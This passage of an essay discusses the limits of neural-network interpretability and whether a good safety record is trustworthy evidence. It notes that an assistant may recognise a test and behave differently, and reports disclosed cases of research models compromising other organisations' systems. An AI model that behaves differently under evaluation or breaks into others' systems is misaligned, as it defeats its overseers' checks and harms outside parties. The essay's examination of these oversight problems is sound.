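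These changes don't prove that a full explanation is impossible. Lindsey says that present-day safety work needs interpretability more than it used to, which would be a reason to change priorities even if the older programme were going well. Still, two of the leading teams have stopped treating a complete account as their main aim, and Cammarata's essay has so far not changed Nanda's view. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, a founder of the field, has said that much of a network may be "unobservable dark matter".

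Scientists and engineers have often used tools they couldn't fully explain. Hyperdimensional notes that people ran steam engines before they had thermodynamics. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) compares neural networks to Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity from many random trials. Physicists have used such simulations even when nobody could follow how the simulations reached a result.

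These comparisons work for a model that predicts the shape of a protein, because a laboratory can check the prediction. They work less well for an assistant that may recognise a test and behave differently. A steam engine runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected, so its record is a good guide to how it will run in future. A good record is weaker evidence for the assistant, so developers need to know at least whether it behaves well for reasons that would still apply outside the test.

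People outside the company have even less evidence to work with. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed cases in which research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Under Amodei's disclosure rules, outsiders would learn how a company had examined its model, but they would also need access to the model to check the findings.
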